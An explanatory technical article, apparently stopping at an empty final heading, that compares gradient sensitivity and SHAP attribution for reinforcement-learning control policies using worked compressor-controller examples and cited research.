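# SHAP and gradient attribution for reinforcement-learning control policies, and what their agreement shows

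## What a control policy computes and what an attribution says about it

A control policy is a function that turns sensor readings into commands for actuators such as motors, valves and compressors. Reinforcement learning produces these functions by trial and error, usually as neural networks with thousands of weights, and it is hard to tell from the weights which readings the commands depend on. Attribution methods try to show this by giving each reading a score. Two common methods are gradients and SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations). Gradients measure how much a command changes when a reading changes slightly. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between a command and its average among the readings. Some engineers compute both and compare how they rank the readings.

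### The control loop

Reinforcement learning describes control as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each time step, the agent receives some or all of the environment's current state and responds with an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* equates the agent, environment and action with what engineers call the controller, plant and control signal. It counts a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment. An action can be a target rather than a voltage. In the chapter's bioreactor example, the agent sets a target temperature and stirring rate, and separate low-level controllers drive the heaters and motors to reach them. An attribution for that agent's policy would cover only the targets, not what the low-level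 controllers do with them.

The policy is the function from what the agent observes to its action. Each number it observes is an input, which much of the literature calls a feature. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task) or, for a plant that runs without end, a discounted total:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ a little below 1.

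Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy for the compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. Their reward is minus the sum of three penalties: one for electricity, one that grows as the tank pressure rises above a reference value, and one for switching fixed-speed compressors too often. With their γ of 0.995 and five-second steps, a penalty about 17 minutes from now counts for 37 percent of the same penalty today. The reward doesn't specify which sensor readings the policy should use, so someone has to examine the trained policy to find out which ones it learned to use.

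The loop is closed because the action changes the next observation. If the compressors deliver more air than the factory consumes, the pressure reading rises at the next step, and the policy responds to a reading that its own command helped produce. An image classifier has no such effect on the next image it receives. Because the policy helps determine which states occur, a competent compressor policy rarely encounters a badly overfilled tank. A policy's on-policy states are the states it visits when it runs. The loop also makes the readings correlated, since the same commands and physics drive all of them.

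### From readings to a command

An engineer can often see directly how a classical controller's output depends on each input. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, for example, is fully specified by three fixed gains, which multiply the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A trained network has no such readable rule, even when it does the same job about as well. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compares policies from five reinforcement-learning algorithms with six classical and model-based controllers on a simulated eight-thruster underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Two of the learned policies and one model-based method, feedback linearisation, had the best combination of success rate and tracking accuracy. PID control also had a 100 percent success rate, but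 its tracking was somewhat less accurate.

Policy networks for such tasks can be small. The example in OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a tutorial, has two hidden layers of 64 units and one output per action dimension. For continuous actions such as torques or compressor levels, the network often outputs a mean action μ(s) for the state s, and the agent adds random noise to it:

a = μ(s) + σz,

where z is standard normal noise and σ sets its size. The noise lets the agent try out commands near the mean while it trains. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the case where σ is fixed and take μ(s) as the thing to explain. They ask, for instance, how a pendulum's angular velocity influences the expected torque. With several actuators μ(s) has several components, so each input of the underwater vehicle's policy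 would have eight scores, one per thruster, unless an analyst adds them up.

A policy network's raw output u is usually unbounded, so it has to be brought within the actuator's limits. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) describes two ways to do this. The training algorithms DDPG and TD3 clip any command beyond the limit to the limit itself, so the command stops responding once u passes that point. Soft actor-critic, another training algorithm, squashes u with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve, so that the command a = M·tanh(u) stays between −M and M. According to *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), a Gaussian squashed this way is the most common action distribution in continuous control. A squashed command responds less and less as u moves away from zero. It climbs from 0 to 76 percent of the limit as u rises from 0 to 1, but only from 96.4 to 99.5 percent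 as u rises from 2 to 3. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists vanishing gradients near the bounds among the well-documented defects of squashing. Attributions for u and for a therefore explain two different functions, and their scores may differ even for the same network.

Training code commonly rescales each input reading, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large empirical comparison of design choices, found this normalisation crucial for good performance in every test environment except one, a simulated hopping robot, and recommends always using it. One unit of normalised pressure might be half a bar, and one unit of normalised demand several cubic metres a minute, so any attribution score per unit of input depends on a scaling that engineers chose for training.

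Some policies also have memory. A recurrent network, such as the long short-term memory layer in Bezold and colleagues' compressor policy, carries an internal state from one step to the next, so the same pressure and forecast can lead to different commands after different histories. Scores that cover only the current readings hold only for the internal state used to compute them.

### Scores for one state and scores for the whole policy

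An attribution gives each input a number meant to express how much that input matters to an output. A local attribution concerns a single state, such as why the policy set the compressors to 64 percent at a particular moment. A global attribution concerns the whole policy, and engineers use it to rank the inputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, reports the same distinction from earlier surveys and groups methods by whether they explain one action, one sequence of interactions, or the policy.

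Analysts usually build a global ranking by averaging local scores. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran trained game-playing policies for 1,000 episodes per game, computed SHAP values on the states the policies visited, and plotted the mean absolute value for each input. Without absolute values, an input that raises the command in half of the states and lowers it equally in the other half would average to zero.

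But averages can hide where an input matters. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) maps gradient scores over the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model from atmospheric science. The system's state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The scores are low on both lobes and peak in the region between them, where a small disturbance easily sends the state to the other lobe. In that region, the variable y scores highest, followed by x, and z scores rather low. A single average over all states would mix the low scores on the lobes with the high scores between them, and it would change with the proportion of each in the sample. A global ranking therefore always depends on which states were sampled as well as on the policy.

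### Three questions about one input

*Null importance* (2026) lists five senses in which an input may be relevant: it may correlate with an outcome, add information that the other variables lack, improve predictions, change the fitted function, or have a causal effect. For control policies, three questions about an input's relevance are especially easy to confuse.

The gradient with respect to an input, such as the pressure reading, measures how much the command responds to a small change in that input while all other inputs stay fixed. It is the slope of the policy at one state, in units of command per unit of input.

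SHAP values address whether an input accounts for the command's departure from average. They compare the present command with a reference and give each input a share of the difference, in units of the command. The difference need not be small. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses their units to distinguish sensitivity from contribution, and illustrates the distinction with Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are zero. A small change in X₁ changes the output by almost the same amount, because the sine is steepest there, while a small change in X₂ barely affects the output, because the cosine is at its peak. Yet the output of 1 comes entirely from the cosine. Similarly, when a high forecast has driven a plant's compressor to its limit, the forecast explains why the command is high, although small changes in the forecast no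 longer alter the command. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the textbook example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so that its slope is zero at the input that raised it.

Papers use "saliency" for different quantities, so a reader has to check the formula. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), on language models, says that gradients measure "sensitivity" and keeps "saliency" for methods that estimate each input's contribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses "saliency" for the gradient itself, as do Bezold and colleagues.

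To find out whether performance would suffer without an input, one has to remove or disable that input, run the closed loop, and measure the return. Examining the policy function isn't enough, because performance also depends on the environment. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this as a common check on explanations, in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops substantially.

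An input can change the command without changing the return. Beechey and colleagues, who treat behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain, describe an autonomous vehicle that turns right at a junction because a road sign points right. The route to the left is equally long, so the sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the distance travelled. Conversely, a reading can have no effect on the command at nearly every step but prevent the one failure that would end the episode.

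The paper on *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring importance in prediction models, cautions that performance-based scores also depend on how an input is removed, such as by shuffling its values or refitting the model without it, and on whether other inputs carry the same information. If two sensors report the same pressure, retraining a policy without one of them may not reduce its performance, while freezing that sensor's value in the already trained policy may reduce it considerably.

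### A compressor policy with two inputs

A policy simple enough to check by hand makes these differences easier to follow. Let

a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d,

where a is the compressor command as a fraction of full output, p is the pressure error (tank pressure minus its target, in normalised units) and d is the forecast demand as a fraction of its maximum. The error p is uniform on −0.1 to 0.1, the forecast d is uniform on 0 to 1, and the two are independent. These numbers come from no real plant, but the signs follow the controller of Bezold and colleagues, whose output falls with pressure and rises with the forecast.

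The command is 0 when pressure is at its maximum and the forecast demand is zero, and 1 when pressure is at its minimum and the forecast demand is at its maximum. It always stays between these values, so the policy needs no clipping or squashing. The policy has no memory, and its average command is 0.5. The least realistic assumption is that pressure and forecast demand are independent, since heavy demand lowers the tank pressure in a working plant.

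In the state p = 0.05, d = 0.9, the tank is slightly over target and the factory is about to need a lot of air. The command is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64. The formula is enough to calculate how far the command would move if either input changed by 0.01. Dividing the command's excess of 0.14 over its average between p and d also requires the distribution of the inputs. Whether the factory would be worse off without the forecast depends on the size of the tank, the pattern of demand and the reward, none of which appears in the formula.

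Neither gradients nor SHAP values take the return into account when they are computed on the command. The two methods measure different properties of the same function, but they have ranked inputs similarly on real controllers often enough that people draw conclusions from the agreement. Bezold and colleagues call it "robust evidence" of what governs their policy. What does an engineer learn about the policy when both methods rank the same input first?

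## How gradient sensitivity is computed for a policy

Gradients are simpler to compute than SHAP values because they require only the trained network and a set of states. The analyst still has to choose which output to differentiate, which states to use and how to scale each input, and any of these choices can change which input ranks first.

### From one state to a ranking

The calculation starts from a single number, such as the command to one compressor. The software feeds a state through the network and stores what each layer computes (the forward pass). It then works back from the output to the inputs, multiplying the slopes of successive layers by the chain rule (the backward pass, or backpropagation). For a network with two hidden layers, the result is

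∂a/∂s = w₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, w₃ is the row of output weights, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the hidden units at the state s. The weights are the same in every state but the slopes in D₁ and D₂ are not, so the gradient varies from state to state. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all inputs.

Bezold and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative,

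g_j(s) = |∂π(s)/∂s_j|,

where π(s) is the policy's output without exploration noise and s_j is the j-th input. They then average over N states s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ᴺ⁾:

G_j = (1/N) Σᵢ g_j(s⁽ⁱ⁾).

They used 800 randomly generated states and the automatic differentiation built into PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

The compressor policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d has derivatives of −2 for pressure and 0.6 for the forecast in every state, so G is 2 for pressure and 0.6 for the forecast whichever states the analyst samples. As a check, raising p by 0.01 with d fixed lowers the command by 0.02. Because G uses the absolute value, it does not show that the command falls as pressure rises.

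For a nonlinear policy, G depends on the states used to compute it. Suppose a policy ignores pressure inside the normal band and responds with a slope of 10 outside it. If 2 percent of its on-policy states lie outside the band, G for pressure is 0.2. If the states are randomly generated and half lie outside the band, G is 5. The first value describes the policy in normal service, while the second gives much more weight to emergencies.

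Gradients are also poorly suited to on/off inputs. For example, Bezold and colleagues' three-compressor policies take as input whether the fixed-speed compressor is on or off. The derivative with respect to that input measures the effect of a slight change from 0 or 1, which never happens in the plant. The difference between the policy's commands at 0 and at 1 would be more informative.

### Which output to differentiate

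For continuous actions, the gradient is usually computed for the mean action μ(s). If the noise scale σ is fixed, a sampled action μ(s) + σz has the same gradient as the mean. If the network also computes σ from the state, the sampled action's gradient has an extra term, z·∂σ/∂s_j, which changes with each draw of z.

The analyst can also differentiate either the raw output u or the command that reaches the actuator. For a squashed command a = M·tanh(u), the chain rule gives

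∂a/∂s_j = M(1 − tanh²u) · ∂u/∂s_j.

The factor in front is the same for every input, so squashing can't change the ranking within any one state. But it gives states with large commands less weight in the average, which can change the global ranking. Suppose u = 0 in one state, with derivatives of 1 for pressure and 2 for the forecast, and u = 2 in another, with derivatives of 4 and 1. The average derivatives of u are 2.5 for pressure and 1.5 for the forecast, so pressure ranks first. With M = 1, squashing shrinks the second state's derivatives to 0.28 and 0.07. The averages become 0.64 and 1.04, so the forecast ranks first. Clipping has a similar effect, with a factor of 1 inside the limits and 0 beyond them.

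A policy with several actuators has a gradient for each one. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) presents separate maps for the up/down, left/right and forward/backward commands of a robot arm. An analyst who wants one score per input has to combine the gradients, and the result depends on whether they are summed before or after taking absolute values. If a rise in pressure increases one compressor's command and lowers another's by the same amount, the gradient of the total command is zero, but the sum of the two absolute gradients is not. The gradient of the total command is a reasonable choice if only the total air supply matters, but it doesn't show how the policy divides the work between compressors.

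### Logits, probabilities and Q-values

A policy that chooses among discrete actions usually computes a score called a logit, z_a, for each action a. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of how reinforcement-learning papers use saliency maps, describes the basic gradient method in the field as differentiating the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a flaw in this choice for classifiers, which use the same softmax. If one adds any function g(s) of the input to every logit, the common factor cancels:

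exp(z_a + g) / Σ_b exp(z_b + g) = exp(g)·exp(z_a) / (exp(g)·Σ_b exp(z_b)) = π_a.

The probabilities stay the same in every state, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∂g/∂s_j, which can be anything.

Suppose a policy switches a compressor on or off using the logits z_on = 0.6d − 2p and z_off = 0, where d is the forecast and p is the pressure. The gradient of z_on ranks pressure first. Adding 3d to both logits gives z_on = 3.6d − 2p and z_off = 3d. This doesn't change the probability of switching the compressor on, but the gradient of z_on now ranks the forecast first.

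*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) built such a shift into a trained image classifier by adding a multiple of the activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer to all the logits. Maps based on logits then highlighted that corner whether the picture showed a football or a dog, while the classifier's outputs and the maps based on probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

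Logit gradients still often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the network contains an implicit model of the data, and that the gradients reflect how typical an input is of a class under that model. In their experiments on image classifiers, the gradients became more informative when training brought this implicit model closer to the real data. This would explain why the gradients look sensible, but not why they should describe how the network chooses between classes.

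Differentiating the probability avoids the problem. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive a formula equivalent to

∂π_a/∂s_j = π_a (∂z_a/∂s_j − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂s_j).

Any shared shift appears in both terms and cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, a method that maps important image regions. It shows that the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps.

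Probabilities also have a drawback, because their gradients nearly vanish when the policy is almost certain which action to take. In the on/off example, the gradients are −0.5 for pressure and 0.15 for the forecast when both actions are equally likely, but only about −0.02 and 0.006 when the probability of "on" is 99 percent. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but accept logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and they also suggest the logarithm of the probability. With only two actions, the difference z_on − z_off avoids both problems. Its gradient is −2 for pressure and 0.6 for the forecast in every state, and adding the same function to both logits doesn't change it.

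The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and adding them up doesn't give a usable overall score. *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2023) weights each gradient by the action's probability before summing. If the policy has only two actions, even this score is zero for every input when both are equally likely, which is where a small change has the most effect on the choice.

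Some agents instead choose the action with the highest Q-value, an estimate of the return that follows from taking an action in a given state. Q-values have the same ambiguity as logits, because adding the same function of the state to all of them doesn't change which is highest. Some Q-networks compute such a function separately, in a value stream that estimates how good the state is, and add it to an advantage stream that compares the actions. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, viewed the two streams separately while developing a game-playing agent. The agent scored well, but its value stream had strong, chaotic gradients, which the researchers traced to two programming errors. A gradient of the whole Q-value would have mixed the two streams, even though the value stream doesn't affect which action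 is chosen.

A Q-network also only estimates the return, so its gradients can reflect accidents of the training data. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) demonstrates this problem with a learned model that predicts the next observation. The paper used the model's mean absolute gradients with respect to the agent's actions to identify which observations the agent controls. About half of the observations selected were distractors that merely varied along with the ones it does control. A policy's own gradients don't have this problem, because the policy is what is being studied, not an estimate of something else.

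### How units affect the ranking

Changing the unit of one input can reverse a gradient ranking. Suppose an engineer records pressure as q = 10p. The same controller is now

a = 0.2 − 0.2q + 0.6d.

The policy's sensitivity to pressure has fallen from 2 to 0.2, so the forecast, still at 0.6, now ranks first. Every compressor would behave as before.

One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the input's standard deviation over the sampled states, which gives the change in command for a typical change in the input. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, which is about 0.058 for p and 0.289 for d. The rescaled scores are 0.115 for pressure and 0.173 for the forecast. Recording pressure as q multiplies the standard deviation by 10 and divides the gradient by 10, so the score stays at 0.115.

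Rescaling reverses the original ranking, in which pressure scored 2 and the forecast 0.6. Both rankings are correct. The command changes more per unit of pressure than per unit of forecast, but the forecast varies five times as much, so it moves the command more in practice. An engineer worried about a sensor error of known size should multiply the gradient by that error instead.

Rescaling by each input's standard deviation also makes the ranking depend on which states are used. A good controller keeps the tank pressure close to its target, so pressure has a small standard deviation across the controller's on-policy states. Better pressure regulation therefore lowers the rescaled score for pressure, even if the gradient doesn't change. Randomly generated states avoid this effect, but the analyst chooses their spread.

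If the training code divides each input by its standard deviation, gradients with respect to the normalised inputs need no further rescaling, provided those standard deviations match the sampled states. This does not hold for other kinds of normalisation, such as dividing by a maximum. Bezold and colleagues, who used normalised inputs, caution that their gradient scores have no direct physical interpretation and recommend using them to rank inputs. However, the ranking also depends on the normalisation.

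### Variations on the plain gradient

Several methods modify the gradient to correct a particular defect. The table shows their results for the compressor policy in the state p = 0.05, d = 0.9, where the command is 0.64.

| Method | Score for input j | Pressure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂π(s)/∂s_j | −2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times input | s_j · ∂π(s)/∂s_j | −0.1 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σₖ ∂π(s + εₖ)/∂s_j, with random noise εₖ | −2 | 0.6 |
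| Integrated gradients, from the baseline s′ = (0, 0.5) | (s_j − s′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂π(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂s_j dα | −0.1 | 0.24 |

Gradient times input does not depend on the input's units, because multiplying the input by 10 divides its gradient by 10. In a linear policy, each product is the term that the input adds to the command. But the score depends on where the input's zero lies. When the tank is exactly on target, p is 0 and so is its score, although the command still responds to pressure with a slope of −2. Measuring pressure as p + 1 instead would change pressure's score in the table from −0.1 to −2.1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives an equivalent example for images, where the method can never highlight a black ball if black is coded as 0.

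Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients to smooth out abrupt changes. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where the pieces meet. When Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an amount too small to see, the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input range worked well for their images, and using more than 50 samples gave little visible improvement. For a controller, the noise would have to be scaled to each input's range.

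Some versions of SmoothGrad average absolute gradients instead of signed ones. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the function, while the absolute average isn't the gradient of any smoothed copy. If a slope alternates between 5 and −5 over tiny distances, the signed average is near 0 and the absolute average is 5. G_j is also an average of absolute gradients, so it can be high for an input whose effects cancel out over any change large enough to matter.

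*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients, which can give an input a nonzero score even where the function is flat. The method averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline to the current input and multiplies by the distance. The paper's example function rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at x = 1. At x = 2, with a baseline of x = 0, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of 1, the function's whole rise. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the current state and at the baseline. In the table, −0.1 and 0.24 add up to 0.14, the amount by which the command exceeds its baseline value of 0.5.

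Software approximates the integral by a sum, and the paper reports that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral. The paper advises checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more evaluations if they don't.

The baseline is harder to choose. The paper recommends one that represents an absence of signal, such as a black image, but a tank has no pressure reading that means "no information". The analyst might use the average state or the target operating point, and the scores can depend heavily on this choice. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each input receives ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but x₂ receives the full score of 1 when the baseline is (1, 0), because x₁ doesn't change along the path. The straight line from the baseline may also pass through states that the plant never visits,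 where training has done little to shape the policy.

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) applies integrated gradients to continuous control, comparing how much a four-legged robot's walking policy depends on different sensor readings. The method requires a differentiable policy, so it suits neural networks, which are differentiable almost everywhere, but not decision trees.

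### Gradients in reinforcement-learning research

Much of the research on gradients in reinforcement learning concerns agents that play games from images, and researchers have often judged the results by eye. Rosynski and colleagues compared several methods on agents for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They considered plain gradients of little use for debugging because the important objects were mixed with so much noise. They preferred guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through each ReLU. But the result is no longer the derivative of the policy, and Sarpong and Commey report that on image classifiers its maps look much the same even after the network's weights are randomised.

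It isn't clear how far the complaint about noise applies to a controller with a handful of sensors. A noisy saliency map contains thousands of scores for one state, while G_j is a single number averaged over hundreds of states. But averaging doesn't fix the problems with units or the choice of output, because those affect every state.

Researchers have also drawn untested conclusions from such maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* found that 11 papers made 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited saliency maps as evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the maps' role as primarily exploratory, and aims to make them a more systematic way to study what agents attend to.

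Xing and colleagues instead trained a new policy whose gradients are cleaner. They had observed that perturbation maps, which measure how much the action probabilities change when part of the image is blurred, are clearer than gradient maps but slow to compute. In a driving simulator that delivered an image every 0.05 seconds, a perturbation map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map 0.0021 seconds.

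Their method first computes perturbation maps for a trained policy, the teacher. It then trains a second policy, the student, on a loss with two parts. The first part, input-gradient regularisation, penalises the student's gradients at every pixel where the teacher's perturbation score is below a threshold. The second, policy distillation, penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities so that the student keeps the teacher's skill.

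The test used a grid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object. The agent and the object counted as important, and the empty tiles as unimportant. The average amount of gradient score on empty tiles fell from 278 for the teacher to 0 for the student, while the amount on the agent and the object rose from 56 to 73. The student played about as well as the teacher and was much more robust to four kinds of adversarial attack, which alter the input slightly to mislead the policy.

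The student's improved robustness suggests that training made the policy itself less sensitive to small changes in irrelevant pixels, rather than just making its maps look cleaner. That is an advantage for an engineer who can deploy the student. But the clean map describes only the student. If the teacher stays in service, it is still as sensitive to the empty tiles as its own noisy map indicates.

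## How SHAP values are computed for a policy

SHAP takes the difference between a policy's command and its average command and divides that difference among the inputs. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Applying the formula to a policy requires an assumption about what command to expect when only some of the inputs are known, and different assumptions can give different SHAP values for the same policy in the same state.

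### Shapley's formula and its axioms

A cooperative game has n players and a function v that gives the payoff v(C) of every group of players C, called a coalition. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining C. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a player adds when the players join one at a time in random order.

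Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. The payoff is 1 if a vote passes and 0 if it fails. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so a party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins second. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓, including the party with two seats.

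Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of all the players together minus the payoff of none.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
- Nullity: a player that adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.

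Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, yet it gives credit to players that add nothing. For a policy, nullity prevents an input from receiving credit if it never changes any coalition's value.

### Turning a policy into a game

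*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as players in a cooperative game and its output as the payoff. For a policy, the payoff is the action, and the value v(C) of a coalition C is the action assigned to a state when only the inputs in C are known.

One example is the compressor policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d in the state p = −0.05, d = 0.9, where the tank is slightly below its target pressure and forecast demand is high. The two inputs are independent, so an unknown input can take its average value, 0 for pressure and 0.5 for the forecast.

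| Known inputs | Calculation | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Pressure | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Forecast | 0.2 + 0 + 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.54 | 0.84 |

Pressure raises the command by 0.10 whether it is added first (0.60 − 0.50) or second (0.84 − 0.74), so its SHAP value is +0.10. The forecast raises the command by 0.24 in either order, so its SHAP value is +0.24. The two values sum to 0.34, the amount by which the command exceeds its average. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all states gives global importances of 0.10 for pressure and 0.15 for the forecast.

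The order in which inputs join makes no difference here because the policy is a sum of separate terms. Lundberg and Lee show that for any linear policy with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its deviation from its average.

When inputs interact, the contribution of each one depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a policy sets the command to the higher of two demand forecasts, A = 0.5 and B = 0.4, and an unknown forecast counts as 0. If A is added first, it contributes 0.5 and B contributes nothing. If B is added first, it contributes 0.4 and A contributes 0.1. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people a similar problem, asking them to divide a prize set by the highest of three scores. The answers agreed better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. That makes SHAP a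 plausible convention for sharing credit, but it is not evidence about what any network computes.

For discrete actions, the payoff has to be the probability of an action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out that adding up discrete actions is meaningless. For example, averaging "start compressor 1" and "start compressor 3" does not give "start compressor 2".

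### Marginal and conditional SHAP

If inputs are correlated, a known input carries information about the unknown ones. Marginal SHAP ignores this information and draws the unknown inputs from their overall distribution:

v(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_rest) ].

Conditional SHAP draws them only from states that match the known inputs:

v(C) = E[ f(X) | X_C = x_C ].

Marginal and conditional SHAP can give quite different attributions even for a policy as simple as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two pressure sensors, both normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The policy uses only the first. Marginal SHAP assigns the whole output to x₁ and zero to x₂. With conditional SHAP, knowing x₂ alone changes the expected output from 0 to ρx₂, so x₂ receives ½ρx₂ and x₁ receives x₁ − ½ρx₂. Bucur (2025) gives equivalent formulas. If both readings are 1 and the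 correlation is 0.9, conditional SHAP assigns 0.45 to the unused sensor and 0.55 to the used one.

The compressor policy's marginal and conditional SHAP values also differ if heavy demand tends to lower the tank pressure. At p = 0.05 and d = 0.9, the tank is over target despite the high forecast, and marginal SHAP gives −0.10 to pressure and +0.24 to the forecast. Suppose pressure and forecast have a correlation of −0.5, and the average of each changes linearly with the other. At a forecast of 0.9 the expected pressure error is −0.04, so a reading of 0.05 is more unusual than it would be if the inputs were independent. The conditional values are about −0.18 for pressure and +0.32 for the forecast. Both pairs sum to 0.14, so checking the sum can't show which version a program has computed.

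Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then assumed that the inputs were independent to make the calculation practical. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek noted in 2023 that earlier reinforcement-learning studies implicitly made the same assumption when they applied the SHAP software directly to a policy. However, the documentation of shapr, an R package that offers marginal, conditional and causal versions of SHAP values, labels its independence approach "not recommended".

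### Conditioning on the states a policy visits

In supervised learning, the conditional distribution comes from a fixed dataset. A policy helps to produce its own data, so Beechey and colleagues use its steady-state distribution, the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. For a continuous action with mean μ(s), they define the coalition value as

v(C) = E[ μ(S) | S_C = s_C ] = Σ_s′ p^π(s′ | s_C) μ(s′),

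where p^π(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following the policy π is in state s′, given the known inputs s_C. To value the coalition that contains only a forecast of 0.9, for example, one would average the commands over all the moments in normal operation when the forecast was 0.9.

Their main argument for this definition is a theorem that, of all functions that depend only on the inputs in C, this one has the smallest mean squared difference from the policy's command. The remaining difference therefore measures how much the unknown inputs are needed to reproduce the policy's behaviour. They also object that marginal filling can create impossible states, such as joint angles that contradict a gripper's position. The network still returns commands for these states, even though the policy never has to act in them.

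The argument for marginal SHAP is that it gives zero credit to any input the policy does not use. Beechey and colleagues reply that this advantage matters little in practice, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. But if the policy in the two-sensor example puts a tiny weight on the second sensor instead of none, marginal SHAP gives that sensor a tiny score, while conditional SHAP still gives it nearly half the credit. An engineer deciding which sensor to calibrate most carefully would want the marginal score.

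Their road-sign example shows both problems. A vehicle follows the arrows on two signs. The first points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. At the first sign, conditional SHAP gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for the probability of turning right, because either is enough to tell which junction the vehicle has reached. Marginal SHAP gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance zero, which matches what the vehicle uses. But to compute these values, it evaluates the policy on a sign that points right and reads 2 miles, which doesn't exist on the route.

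The choice depends on whether the engineer wants to know which inputs the function uses (marginal SHAP) or which inputs carry information about the command (conditional SHAP). Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. Beechey and colleagues give no continuous-control example because it would require estimating the steady-state distribution and many conditional averages.

### Causal SHAP on a robot arm

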